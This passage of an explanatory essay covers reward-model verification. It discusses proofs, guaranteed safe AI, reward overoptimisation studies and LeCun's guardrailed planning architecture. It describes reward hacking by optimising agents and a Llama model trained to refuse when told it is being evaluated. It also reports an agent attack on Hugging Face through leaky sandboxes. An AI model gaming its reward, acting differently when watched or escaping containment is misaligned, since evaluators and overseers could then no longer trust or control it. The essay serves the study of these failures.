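Santos-Grueiro gives two illustrations. In the first, a simulated grid with lava, one agent always avoids the lava, while another takes the safe path only where it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise risks a shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes with guardrails in every layout, the agents failed 0.009 and 0.008 per cent of the time. When guardrails appeared only half the time, the first agent failed in 0.024 per cent of episodes and the second in 48.4 per cent. In the second illustration, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small public language model, to output a "refuse" label when its instructions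 announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. It did so on every unseen prompt. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases, and in two-thirds of the cases it gave no valid label at all. The experiment shows that a model can be trained to switch its behaviour when told it is being evaluated, but not how often models develop such a switch without deliberate training.

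The paper also shows that the less information a model has about whether it is being tested or deployed, the less its behaviour can differ between the two. If it has no such information, its behaviour must be the same on average. Evaluators can therefore reduce the possible difference by making their tests harder to recognise.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem doesn't cover inspecting a reward model. Developers can give a separate reward model any input they like, and they can look inside it. Two reward models with damage weights of −2.2 and −2.8 give identical answers to the two test questions, but anyone who reads the weights can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro also argues that evaluators need information beyond inputs and outputs, and adds that establishing which internal features correspond to robust alignment is still an open problem. So far, being able to look inside a reward model with eight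 billion parameters is mostly a theoretical advantage.

### Proof relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to supply proofs, or at least mathematically sound bounds on the risk of failure. They argue that testing isn't enough, because conditions can change afterwards. If a driverless car covers a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but the rate can rise above that if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

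Their proposal, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model, ideally as a proof that others can check. For the thermostat, the world model might describe how the heater, the windows and the weather change the temperature. The specification might be that the bedroom never falls below 16°C. The verifier would then prove that the controller, which can be completely opaque, meets this specification in all the weather the model covers.

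Dalrymple and colleagues count reward functions with an upper limit as safety specifications but exclude unbounded ones, because the agent should be able to satisfy the specification completely and then have no reason to push further. They rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which completely captures everything people might want in every context. A reward model verified for all situations would have to be at or near level 7. They describe existing learned reward models as ambiguous, sensitive to assumptions and usually not interpretable, and say much work remains before these models can be a reliable source of specifications.

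The progress and damage example shows what happens when the specification is slightly wrong. Suppose engineers specify that the robot must accept a job exactly when progress minus 2.8 times damage is positive, and prove that it does. The proof holds for every possible job, so it guarantees that the robot will wrongly refuse a job with 5 units of progress and 2 of damage. If the specification uses 1.2 instead of 2.8, the proof guarantees that the robot will wrongly accept a job with 3 units of progress and 2 of damage. A proof eliminates the errors that come from checking only a sample of jobs, but it doesn't correct errors in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and add that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system optimising for it is a strong planner.

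Narrower properties are easier to certify. Because the robot's damage weight is negative, more damage always lowers a job's score when the other features stay the same. Checking the sign proves this for infinitely many jobs. The proof would rule out a reward model that rewards damage, but it can't distinguish a weight of −2 from one of −2.8. It also applies only to the number labelled "damage", however the system computes that number. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest similarly modest but useful proofs, such as proofs that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials or that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens.

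The most obvious objection to this programme is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps still holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, that is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. They also argue that an AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This seems right, but an accurate model inside an AI may be no use to human checkers who can't read it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose allowing for a set of possible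 human behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for each one, but the verifier can approve fewer useful actions as that set gets wider.

Finally, they reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They defend specifications similarly, arguing that most other approaches also need some formal statement of what to optimise. Both points are fair as comparisons with testing, but neither makes human values easier to specify.

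Learning the world model from data introduces further problems. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish that a world model is safe to use, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version of it, with a measured gap between the two, so that a verifier can work on the symbolic one. There are early results for parts of this approach, but the full system is still only a proposal.

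### Proofs about neural networks in 2026

Engineers can already prove some things about neural networks. Most such proofs show that a network's outputs stay within a stated range for every input in a stated range. Others cover a system that contains a network, showing, for example, that a controller keeps a drone inside a safe region. As a rough guide to scale, Leike and colleagues described proofs in 2018 for networks with over a million parameters, and Skywork-Reward is about eight thousand times that size. Specifying the range of inputs is also difficult. An engineer can write down "every image that differs from this one by a slight change in brightness", but a useful proof about a reward model would need something like "every answer that would mislead the reader", which an engineer can't write down as a range.

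Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI that aims to extend what people can prove. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says that it may be intractable to prove directly that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable. She favours using a neural certificate instead. The classic example of a certificate is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number always falls until the system reaches its resting point, the system is stable. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so an AI can learn a candidate and a small trusted program can check it. Someone still has to decide that stability is the property they want.

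The programme has changed course since its original thesis of early 2024, which aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in critical industries, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected many of the abilities he needed to arrive without that research. According to Ammann, his successor, the £18 million set aside for it has gone to mathematical tools, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027. ARIA's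 *Safeguarded AI* web page lists a further £22 million for eight projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use.

These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and politics, so the change isn't evidence that the proofs failed. Still, the new targets are systems such as firewalls, whose correct behaviour engineers can specify fairly precisely. Ammann lists turning many people's preferences into a specification as one of the programme's open problems. She also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with particular care.

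A proof checker is a small, verified reward function that seems able to train a far more capable agent. Dalrymple and colleagues note that it can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code. It can reward an AI for each valid proof, and the reward stays just as accurate even if the AI becomes vastly better at mathematics than the people who wrote the checker. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple says that this kind of feedback is much harder to exploit than a set of software tests, because a proof has to hold for every case. But the checker rewards proofs of whatever statement it receives. If the AI also translates people's wishes into that statement, it can earn full reward by proving something easier than what they meant.

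## How optimisation finds a reward model's errors

Nobody can yet prove that a learned reward model scores every answer correctly, so developers test it on a sample. Suppose a reward model is right about all answers except one in a million, and scores those faulty answers above everything else. The checkers draw 100,000 answers at random and compare each score with the true one. The chance that they never see a faulty answer is

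0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

About nine times in ten, the reward model passes with a perfect record. An agent then writes 10 million answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of them is faulty is

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995,

and if there is a faulty answer in the pile, the agent keeps it.

This arithmetic assumes that the checkers and the agent draw answers independently from the same source. Real faults tend to cluster. If all the faulty answers belong to one question in a thousand, then one answer in a thousand to that question is faulty, and an agent that gets the question needs only a few thousand tries. An agent that learns by reinforcement also shifts its draws towards whatever has scored well so far. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing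 apologies. A policy can reach a fault like that gradually, by adding one apology at a time, without needing a lucky draw.

If checkers find no faults in n independently drawn answers, they can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. To keep the agent's chance of finding a fault in 10 million tries down to 1 per cent, the rate has to be below one in a billion, and establishing that takes about 3 billion test answers with no faults. That is 300 times as many answers as the agent writes, and the ratio stays the same however many it tries. Real reward models also have far more faults than this imaginary one. The two public models that Nadaf tested ranked about six pairs in every hundred wrongly.

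### When a low test error limits the loss

A low test error can guarantee a good result if the test gives every possible answer enough probability. Suppose the test draws answer a with probability D(a), and the reward model's average error over these draws is ε. The error on answer a can't exceed ε/D(a), because otherwise that answer alone would push the average above ε. If every possible answer has a probability of at least p, no error exceeds ε/p. An agent that picks the highest-scoring answer then loses at most 2ε/p of true reward, since the reward model can overrate the chosen answer by at most ε/p and underrate the best one by at most the same amount.

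With 100 equally likely answers, an average error of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.2. With a million, the same average error gives a limit of 2,000, which rules nothing out if true rewards run from 0 to 1. The agent can then lose everything, because a reward model could score one worthless answer slightly above 1 and all the others correctly. Its average error would be about one in a million, but the agent would choose the worthless answer. Language models can choose from far more than a million answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, a model can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different sequences of 100 pieces.

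Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove general versions of both results. A sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed test error above zero, some realistic distributions of test data allow a reward model to achieve that error and still produce a policy with high regret.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, in the hope that the agent will stay among answers the reward model knows. They measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

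KL = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) ),

where π₀(a) is the probability that the starting policy gives answer a, and π(a) is the probability under the trained one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If an answer used to appear once in a million times and the trained policy gives it every time, the divergence is log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

The agent now maximises its average score minus β times the divergence, where β sets how strict the penalty is. The best policy under this rule makes each answer's probability proportional to π₀(a) · exp(score/β). Suppose the starting policy gives the one faulty answer once in a million times, and that answer scores 1 while all the others score 0. The agent then gives the faulty answer about 2 per cent of the time with β at 0.1, and 99.8 per cent of the time with β at 0.05. A strict enough penalty works, but it depends on how rare an answer is under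 the starting policy, not on how good it is, so an excellent answer that is equally rare faces the same penalty. Fluri and colleagues prove that low test error can still go with high regret under penalties of this kind.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how large the errors can get. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) Errors are *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t² under the starting policy. An agent can raise the share of answers with errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred. This adds at least 10 to its average score, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.08 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, it again gains at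 least 10, and the divergence is about 0.00015 nats. The agent can make the divergence as small as it likes by targeting still larger errors, so even a very strict penalty permits a policy whose score is enormous and whose answers are no better than before.

By contrast, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed, assuming it has no ceiling of its own. They sampled scores from two public reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for word sequences that one of the models would score too highly. The best one was so unnatural that using it 1 per cent of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of under 0.03 points. These results are evidence against heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent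 of quality. A ceiling on the score rules out the heavy-tailed case, and engineers can prove that a reward function has one. But a ceiling doesn't rule out failures like the β example, where the faulty answer scored only 1.

### Features the reward leaves out

A reward model can also be right about everything it measures but leave out something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of attributes that people value, and give a robot a reward that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles anywhere, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible level. If an unrewarded attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute and score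 higher, so the optimisation wouldn't have settled yet.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is their sum. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and about 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 17.6. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

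| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Best point | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the incomplete reward helps, and someone who checked the results halfway would have approved it. In this version the loss is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the condition under which the loss is not limited. If no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while the true reward stays above a given level, then optimising any incomplete reward of their kind eventually drives the true reward below that level, provided a neglected attribute can fall far enough.

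People inspecting this reward function would find nothing wrong, since both of its weights have the right sign and size. The problem is worse for a reward model that people are supposed to read, because a short list of features is easier to check but more likely to leave out something that matters. A longer list helps, though agents can exploit long lists of written criteria too.

Other errors come from the comparisons themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a small example in which people judge situations partly by what they are likely to lead to, that a reward model can fit the judgments as well as possible and still lead the agent that maximises it to a severely bad outcome. The human judges of Breakout made this kind of error in judgment when they rewarded hitting the ball.

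Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much people would have to tell a reward model to make it safe. They consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. For the result to stay above a safety threshold V, they prove that the reward function must contain at least

(1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried, taking the most attainable outcome and averaging over the environments it might face. The number v is roughly the true reward that comes from maximising an arbitrary reward function, and D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. The answer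 to a comparison carries at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons.

A large company could afford that many. Marklund and colleagues think that realistic numbers are astronomically higher, because an outcome is an entire future and specifying a single safe one might take terabytes. But their bound relies on the strong assumption that knowing the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People do generalise between outcomes; for example, they know that a fire would be bad in any house if they know it is bad in one. Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes that fall into clusters with a shared reward, and argue that the bound would stay about as high. But they still treat the clusters as independent of one another, so the result depends on how widely human values generalise, which the theorem cannot establish.

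If they are even roughly right, the proposal's preference for a small reward model is a serious handicap. The weights of a readable function with 100 weights of 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits. Any other information about what people want would have to come from the choice of features.

### Measuring the turning point

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. They needed far more human judgments than they could afford to plot true reward against optimisation, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

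They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the policy writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself, and in most runs they used no KL penalty. Under both methods the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score R well:

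best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. (This β is unrelated to the strictness of a penalty.) For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers, and the gain would fall to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when they then tested it on up to 60,000.

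Gao and colleagues explain the two parts of the curve differently. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus random noise, and the noise varies as much as the true score does. If both follow a bell curve, half of any gain in the proxy score comes from the true score and half from noise. This noise slows the improvement but never reverses it. They attribute the reversal mainly to distribution shift. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in that data.

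Here is what happened to one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", when the proxy had 12 million parameters:

| Best of | Answer kept | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results on single questions are noisier than the averages, but this one also shows a weakness of the method. The answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold model gives a higher score to the pothole. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the additional gap between the gold model and what people want.

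Larger proxies did better. As their size increased, α and β changed smoothly in best-of-n, while in reinforcement learning α stayed about the same and β fell. More data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons, but below that, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing. Guessing gives a held-out loss of 0.693, four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of size. If that holds, it would help anyone who wants to verify a reward model by testing it.

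Reinforcement learning took much more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so a limit in nats that suits one method doesn't carry over to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score at its peak.

Gao and colleagues found that larger policies did not overoptimise more, which is the most relevant result for a far more capable agent. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using the proxy of 12 million parameters and then one of 3 billion. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimise substantially faster.

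This is evidence against a size mismatch being dangerous in itself, since the 6-billion-parameter policy was 500 times the size of the smaller proxy. But the evidence comes from only two policies, both trained for similar numbers of steps on ordinary prompts. Gao and colleagues add that neither policy was powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they advise caution in extrapolating their curves to models that could.

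### Later experiments with stronger policies

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists mixed evidence on whether more capable agents exploit reward errors more. In one group of experiments, a policy with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. These experiments are only indirectly relevant here because they used direct alignment, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In other cases, more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards.

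Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the policy's size more widely, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their policies wrote stories, and their reward models were language models that compared two stories and picked the better one. Some reward models wrote out their reasoning first ("Thinking") and others gave only a verdict ("Answer-Only"). The gold model had 32 billion parameters, was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79 per cent of held-out vote results. It compared each policy's stories at intervals over about 460 training steps. Raychev and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points usually means winning about ten out of eleven comparisons.

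With judges of 4 billion parameters, the results were:

| Policy size | When the gold rating peaked under the Thinking judge | Lead of the Answer-Only policy at its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | near the end | −35 |
| 1.7 billion | near the end | +113 |
| 4 billion | around step 320 | +135 |
| 8 billion | around step 130 | +302 |

Under the Thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak of the four, then started to decline long before the others. Under the Answer-Only judge, larger policies did better, and the 8-billion policy was still near its best at step 450. So a more capable policy can overoptimise sooner, but whether it does seems to depend on the reward model. Raychev and colleagues say their data fit the idea that larger policies exploit a judge's weaknesses earlier, but do not prove it.

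Judges that scored higher on a fixed test often trained worse policies. Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than Answer-Only judges on a fixed set of stories at every size, yet Answer-Only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Within one Thinking judge's training, a version that scored 79.2 per cent on the fixed test trained a better policy than a later version that scored 82.3 per cent. These findings go against the suggestion that equal test results mean equal robustness, and they make test accuracy, the usual evidence for a reward model, look like a poor basis for certifying one.

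These results warrant caution. The two kinds of judge differed in training as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold model was an Answer-Only model from the same family, so it may have shared the Answer-Only judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had a different large model compare 80 pairs of stories from the peak policies, it preferred the Answer-Only story in only 42. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94 per cent of the Answer-Only policy's highly rated stories began with the same line, which a human reader might well call overoptimisation of the gold model.

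In both of these studies, larger learned reward models had an advantage, which counts against using a small one. In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, Answer-Only judges became more useful as their size increased, even beyond the size of the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Neither study included a reward model that a person could read, so they can't rule out that a well-designed small function would do better.

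### Testing again as the agent improves

Developers might respond to this by repeatedly testing the reward model on the agent's latest answers. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, describe how such testing can go wrong when a reward has several parts. In one experiment, a policy had to solve school maths problems and put each answer in a box, and one verifier checked for the box. They audited this verifier by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random fully successful answer above a random failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

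As the policy improved, the verifier's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although the verifier could still detect missing boxes almost perfectly. The policy had learned to use the box, so 96 per cent of its failures now had one but got the maths wrong, up from 16 per cent before training. A box checker cannot tell those failures from successes. If q is the share of failures that pass the check, a perfect checker gets an AUC of 1 − q/2, which is 0.92 before training and 0.52 after.

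Acting on such an audit can do harm. In a study on heart recordings, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained a verifier on the policy's recent outputs, using overall success as the label. The verifier became worse at its own task on outputs from other sources, and the system's final choices violated more constraints. The remedy is to test each part on the kind of failure it is meant to catch and to keep examples of that failure in the training data, including ones the current agent no longer produces. This is easier with an interpretable reward model, because the checkers know what each part is for.

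### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to stop optimising early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping in their experiments. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. Developers still have to know when to stop, and without a gold model they see only the proxy score, which keeps rising.

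Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule from the amount of data. In their model, the most that optimisation can gain is proportional to

√min(K, log(pM)),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. A million comparisons support at most 13.8 nats, which is exactly what it costs to turn a one-in-a-million answer into a certainty. To double the gain at p = 1, developers would have to raise the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion.

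Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The formula fitted well, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They used a single starting policy and only selected or reweighted its answers, so the rule remains untested on an agent that learns new behaviour.

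Limits like this can greatly reduce performance. When Raychev and colleagues varied the strictness of the penalty with an Answer-Only judge, the policy's peak gold rating was 357 at the strictest setting and 1,122 at the loosest. Loosening the penalty mostly raised the gold rating, although one step in the middle lowered it slightly, so the strictest setting greatly reduced the rating for no clear benefit. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result for their idealised agents. Under mild conditions, some limited amount of optimisation makes even a very crude reward function better than none, but a limit tight enough for safety also caps what the agent can achieve.

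Another defence is to use an *ensemble* of several reward models and either average their scores or take the lowest. If five models each had independent faults in one answer in a million, all five would be wrong about the same answer only once in 10³⁰. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to share faults, and taking the lowest score doesn't help when all five are wrong. In McKinney and colleagues' small two-room world, averaging five networks was enough to keep every new agent from failing. For language models, *PIRA* (2025), which proposes its own reward model design, says that ensembles provide partial robustness. Ensembles also multiply the computation needed for training and scoring by the number of models, and the checkers would have to verify each one.

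Developers can also correct the reward model during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in their model a person who updates the incomplete reward at intervals can end up better off even if the robot's behaviour is otherwise as unhelpful as possible. Gao and colleagues estimate from their curves that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score, so going from eight rounds to sixteen adds only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model* proposes a defence in which the reward model adapts to the policy's internal states as they change. As in the Atari experiments, each correction produces a new reward model that nobody has verified.

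*Pessimism* means lowering an answer's score when the reward model is uncertain about it, for example by taking the lowest score in an ensemble. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that an agent trained on the most likely reward function can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, as long as the data cover the right situations. Pessimism would have protected the agent at the start of this section only if the reward model had been uncertain about the agent's faulty answers, and a model can be confidently wrong. Pessimism also lowers the scores of good answers that nobody has tried before. For example, a pessimistic reward model trained only on human games of Go would probably have given Move 37 a low score.

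## LeCun's fixed cost module and Byrnes's objections

In the experiments so far, a reward model trained an agent but played no part in what the agent did afterward. In a 2022 position paper, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed putting the reward function inside the finished agent. It would score each plan before the agent acts, and learning could not alter it. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that nobody knows how to write the fixed function that the design's safety depends on.

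### How the agent chooses an action

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) divides the agent into modules. *Perception* turns sensor readings into a list of numbers that represents the current state of the world. The *actor* proposes a sequence of actions, and the *world model* predicts the states that would follow. The *cost module* gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun likens to discomfort. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the agent looks for actions with low predicted costs. A *short-term memory* stores states and their costs, and a *configurator* adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

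The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the *Intrinsic Cost*, which measures how bad the current state is. Engineers write it in advance, and training can't change it. TC is the *Trainable Critic*, a learned estimate of future intrinsic cost, which makes it a value function with the sign reversed. To train it, the agent takes a past state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between that cost and the critic's prediction.

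Suppose a household robot has to take a cup of tea upstairs. The actor proposes running. The world model predicts that running will spill hot tea on a child's arm, and the Intrinsic Cost assigns that outcome a high cost. The actor revises the plan until it can't find one with a lower cost. The robot takes the first step of the plan, then plans again from what it sees. Control engineers have planned this way since the 1950s, but in LeCun's version the agent learns the world model and part of the cost.

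LeCun suggests that the Intrinsic Cost could give a robot something like pain when a force overloads it and something like hunger when its battery runs low. The robot could find human company and praise rewarding, and human pain unpleasant. It could also be curious about new situations and uncomfortable when it holds a dangerous tool. Meta AI, LeCun's employer at the time, adds violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour to this list in its account of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. LeCun says the module must be immutable, because otherwise the agent could drift towards bad behaviour.

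### Why LeCun expects the agent to obey

LeCun starts by criticising language models. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) argues that a model has some chance e of leaving the set of correct answers with each token it writes, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1 per cent and n is 500, the probability is 0.7 per cent. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can never recover from one, and both assumptions are doubtful. LeCun concludes from it that such models are not controllable without a major redesign. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says that AI systems should instead be safe by design.

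An agent that plans only carries out the lowest-cost plan it has found. Engineers can therefore add *guardrail objectives*, which are fixed cost terms for safety, and apply them to every state in the predicted sequence. If the agent plans at several levels, such as getting to the airport and, within that, finding a taxi, the guardrails apply at each level. LeCun concludes that such systems must satisfy their objectives, and that guardrails can make them safe by construction. He compares choosing the objectives to making laws, which is how societies already design objectives for people and for "superhuman entities". The comparison is apt, but lawmakers keep amending laws because people find loopholes.

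LeCun has kept to this position in 2026. He left Meta late in 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a new company that raised $1.03 billion to develop world models, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). In his April lecture *World Models* (2026), LeCun again had the agent search for actions "subject to safety guardrails" and listed "controllable and safe" among the properties of the systems AMI Labs wants to build. He also said in the lecture that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

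In October, LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents with AI agents, including the July attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents did exactly what people had asked and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky. He may be right about the sandboxes, but guardrails would also have to stop an agent that breaks into a company while doing exactly what it was asked.

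LeCun's argument shows that if the search works, the agent picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. This doesn't guarantee that the agent obeys the guardrails, because his equations add the guardrail costs to the task cost, so a large gain on the task can outweigh a guardrail. Suppose a slow plan has a task cost of 10 and a guardrail cost of 0, and a fast plan has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 5. The totals are 10 and 6, so the agent picks the fast plan. Engineers could prevent this with a hard limit that rejects any plan whose guardrail cost is too high, which may be what LeCun means by "subject to".

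The Intrinsic Cost is also a weighted sum of separate drives:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

The drives never change, but the configurator sets their weights u₁, u₂ and so on to suit the task. If it gave the human-pain drive a weight of zero, the drive would remain as the engineers wrote it but have no effect. The engineers would also have to keep the weights of the safety terms fixed.

Finally, the agent doesn't always plan. Planning is slow, so LeCun has the agent train a separate policy to imitate the results of its planning. When the agent follows this policy, it doesn't use the world model or the cost before acting. The guardrails then affect its actions only through the policy's training, as a reward model does in a chatbot. An engineer could require every action to pass the guardrails first, but this would make the agent somewhat slower.

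The planners published in 2026 can't show whether guardrails would hold, because their costs measure only progress towards a goal. The planner in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) samples sequences of actions, predicts the resulting states, and picks the sequence whose states are closest on average to an encoded picture of the goal. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) also uses a goal picture, and reports about 97 per cent success in a simulated pair of rooms where the wall's position varies. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou, LeCun and colleagues train the representation itself so that distance approximates the cost of reaching the goal, which improved planning on simple control tasks.

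### Hunger, pain and curiosity

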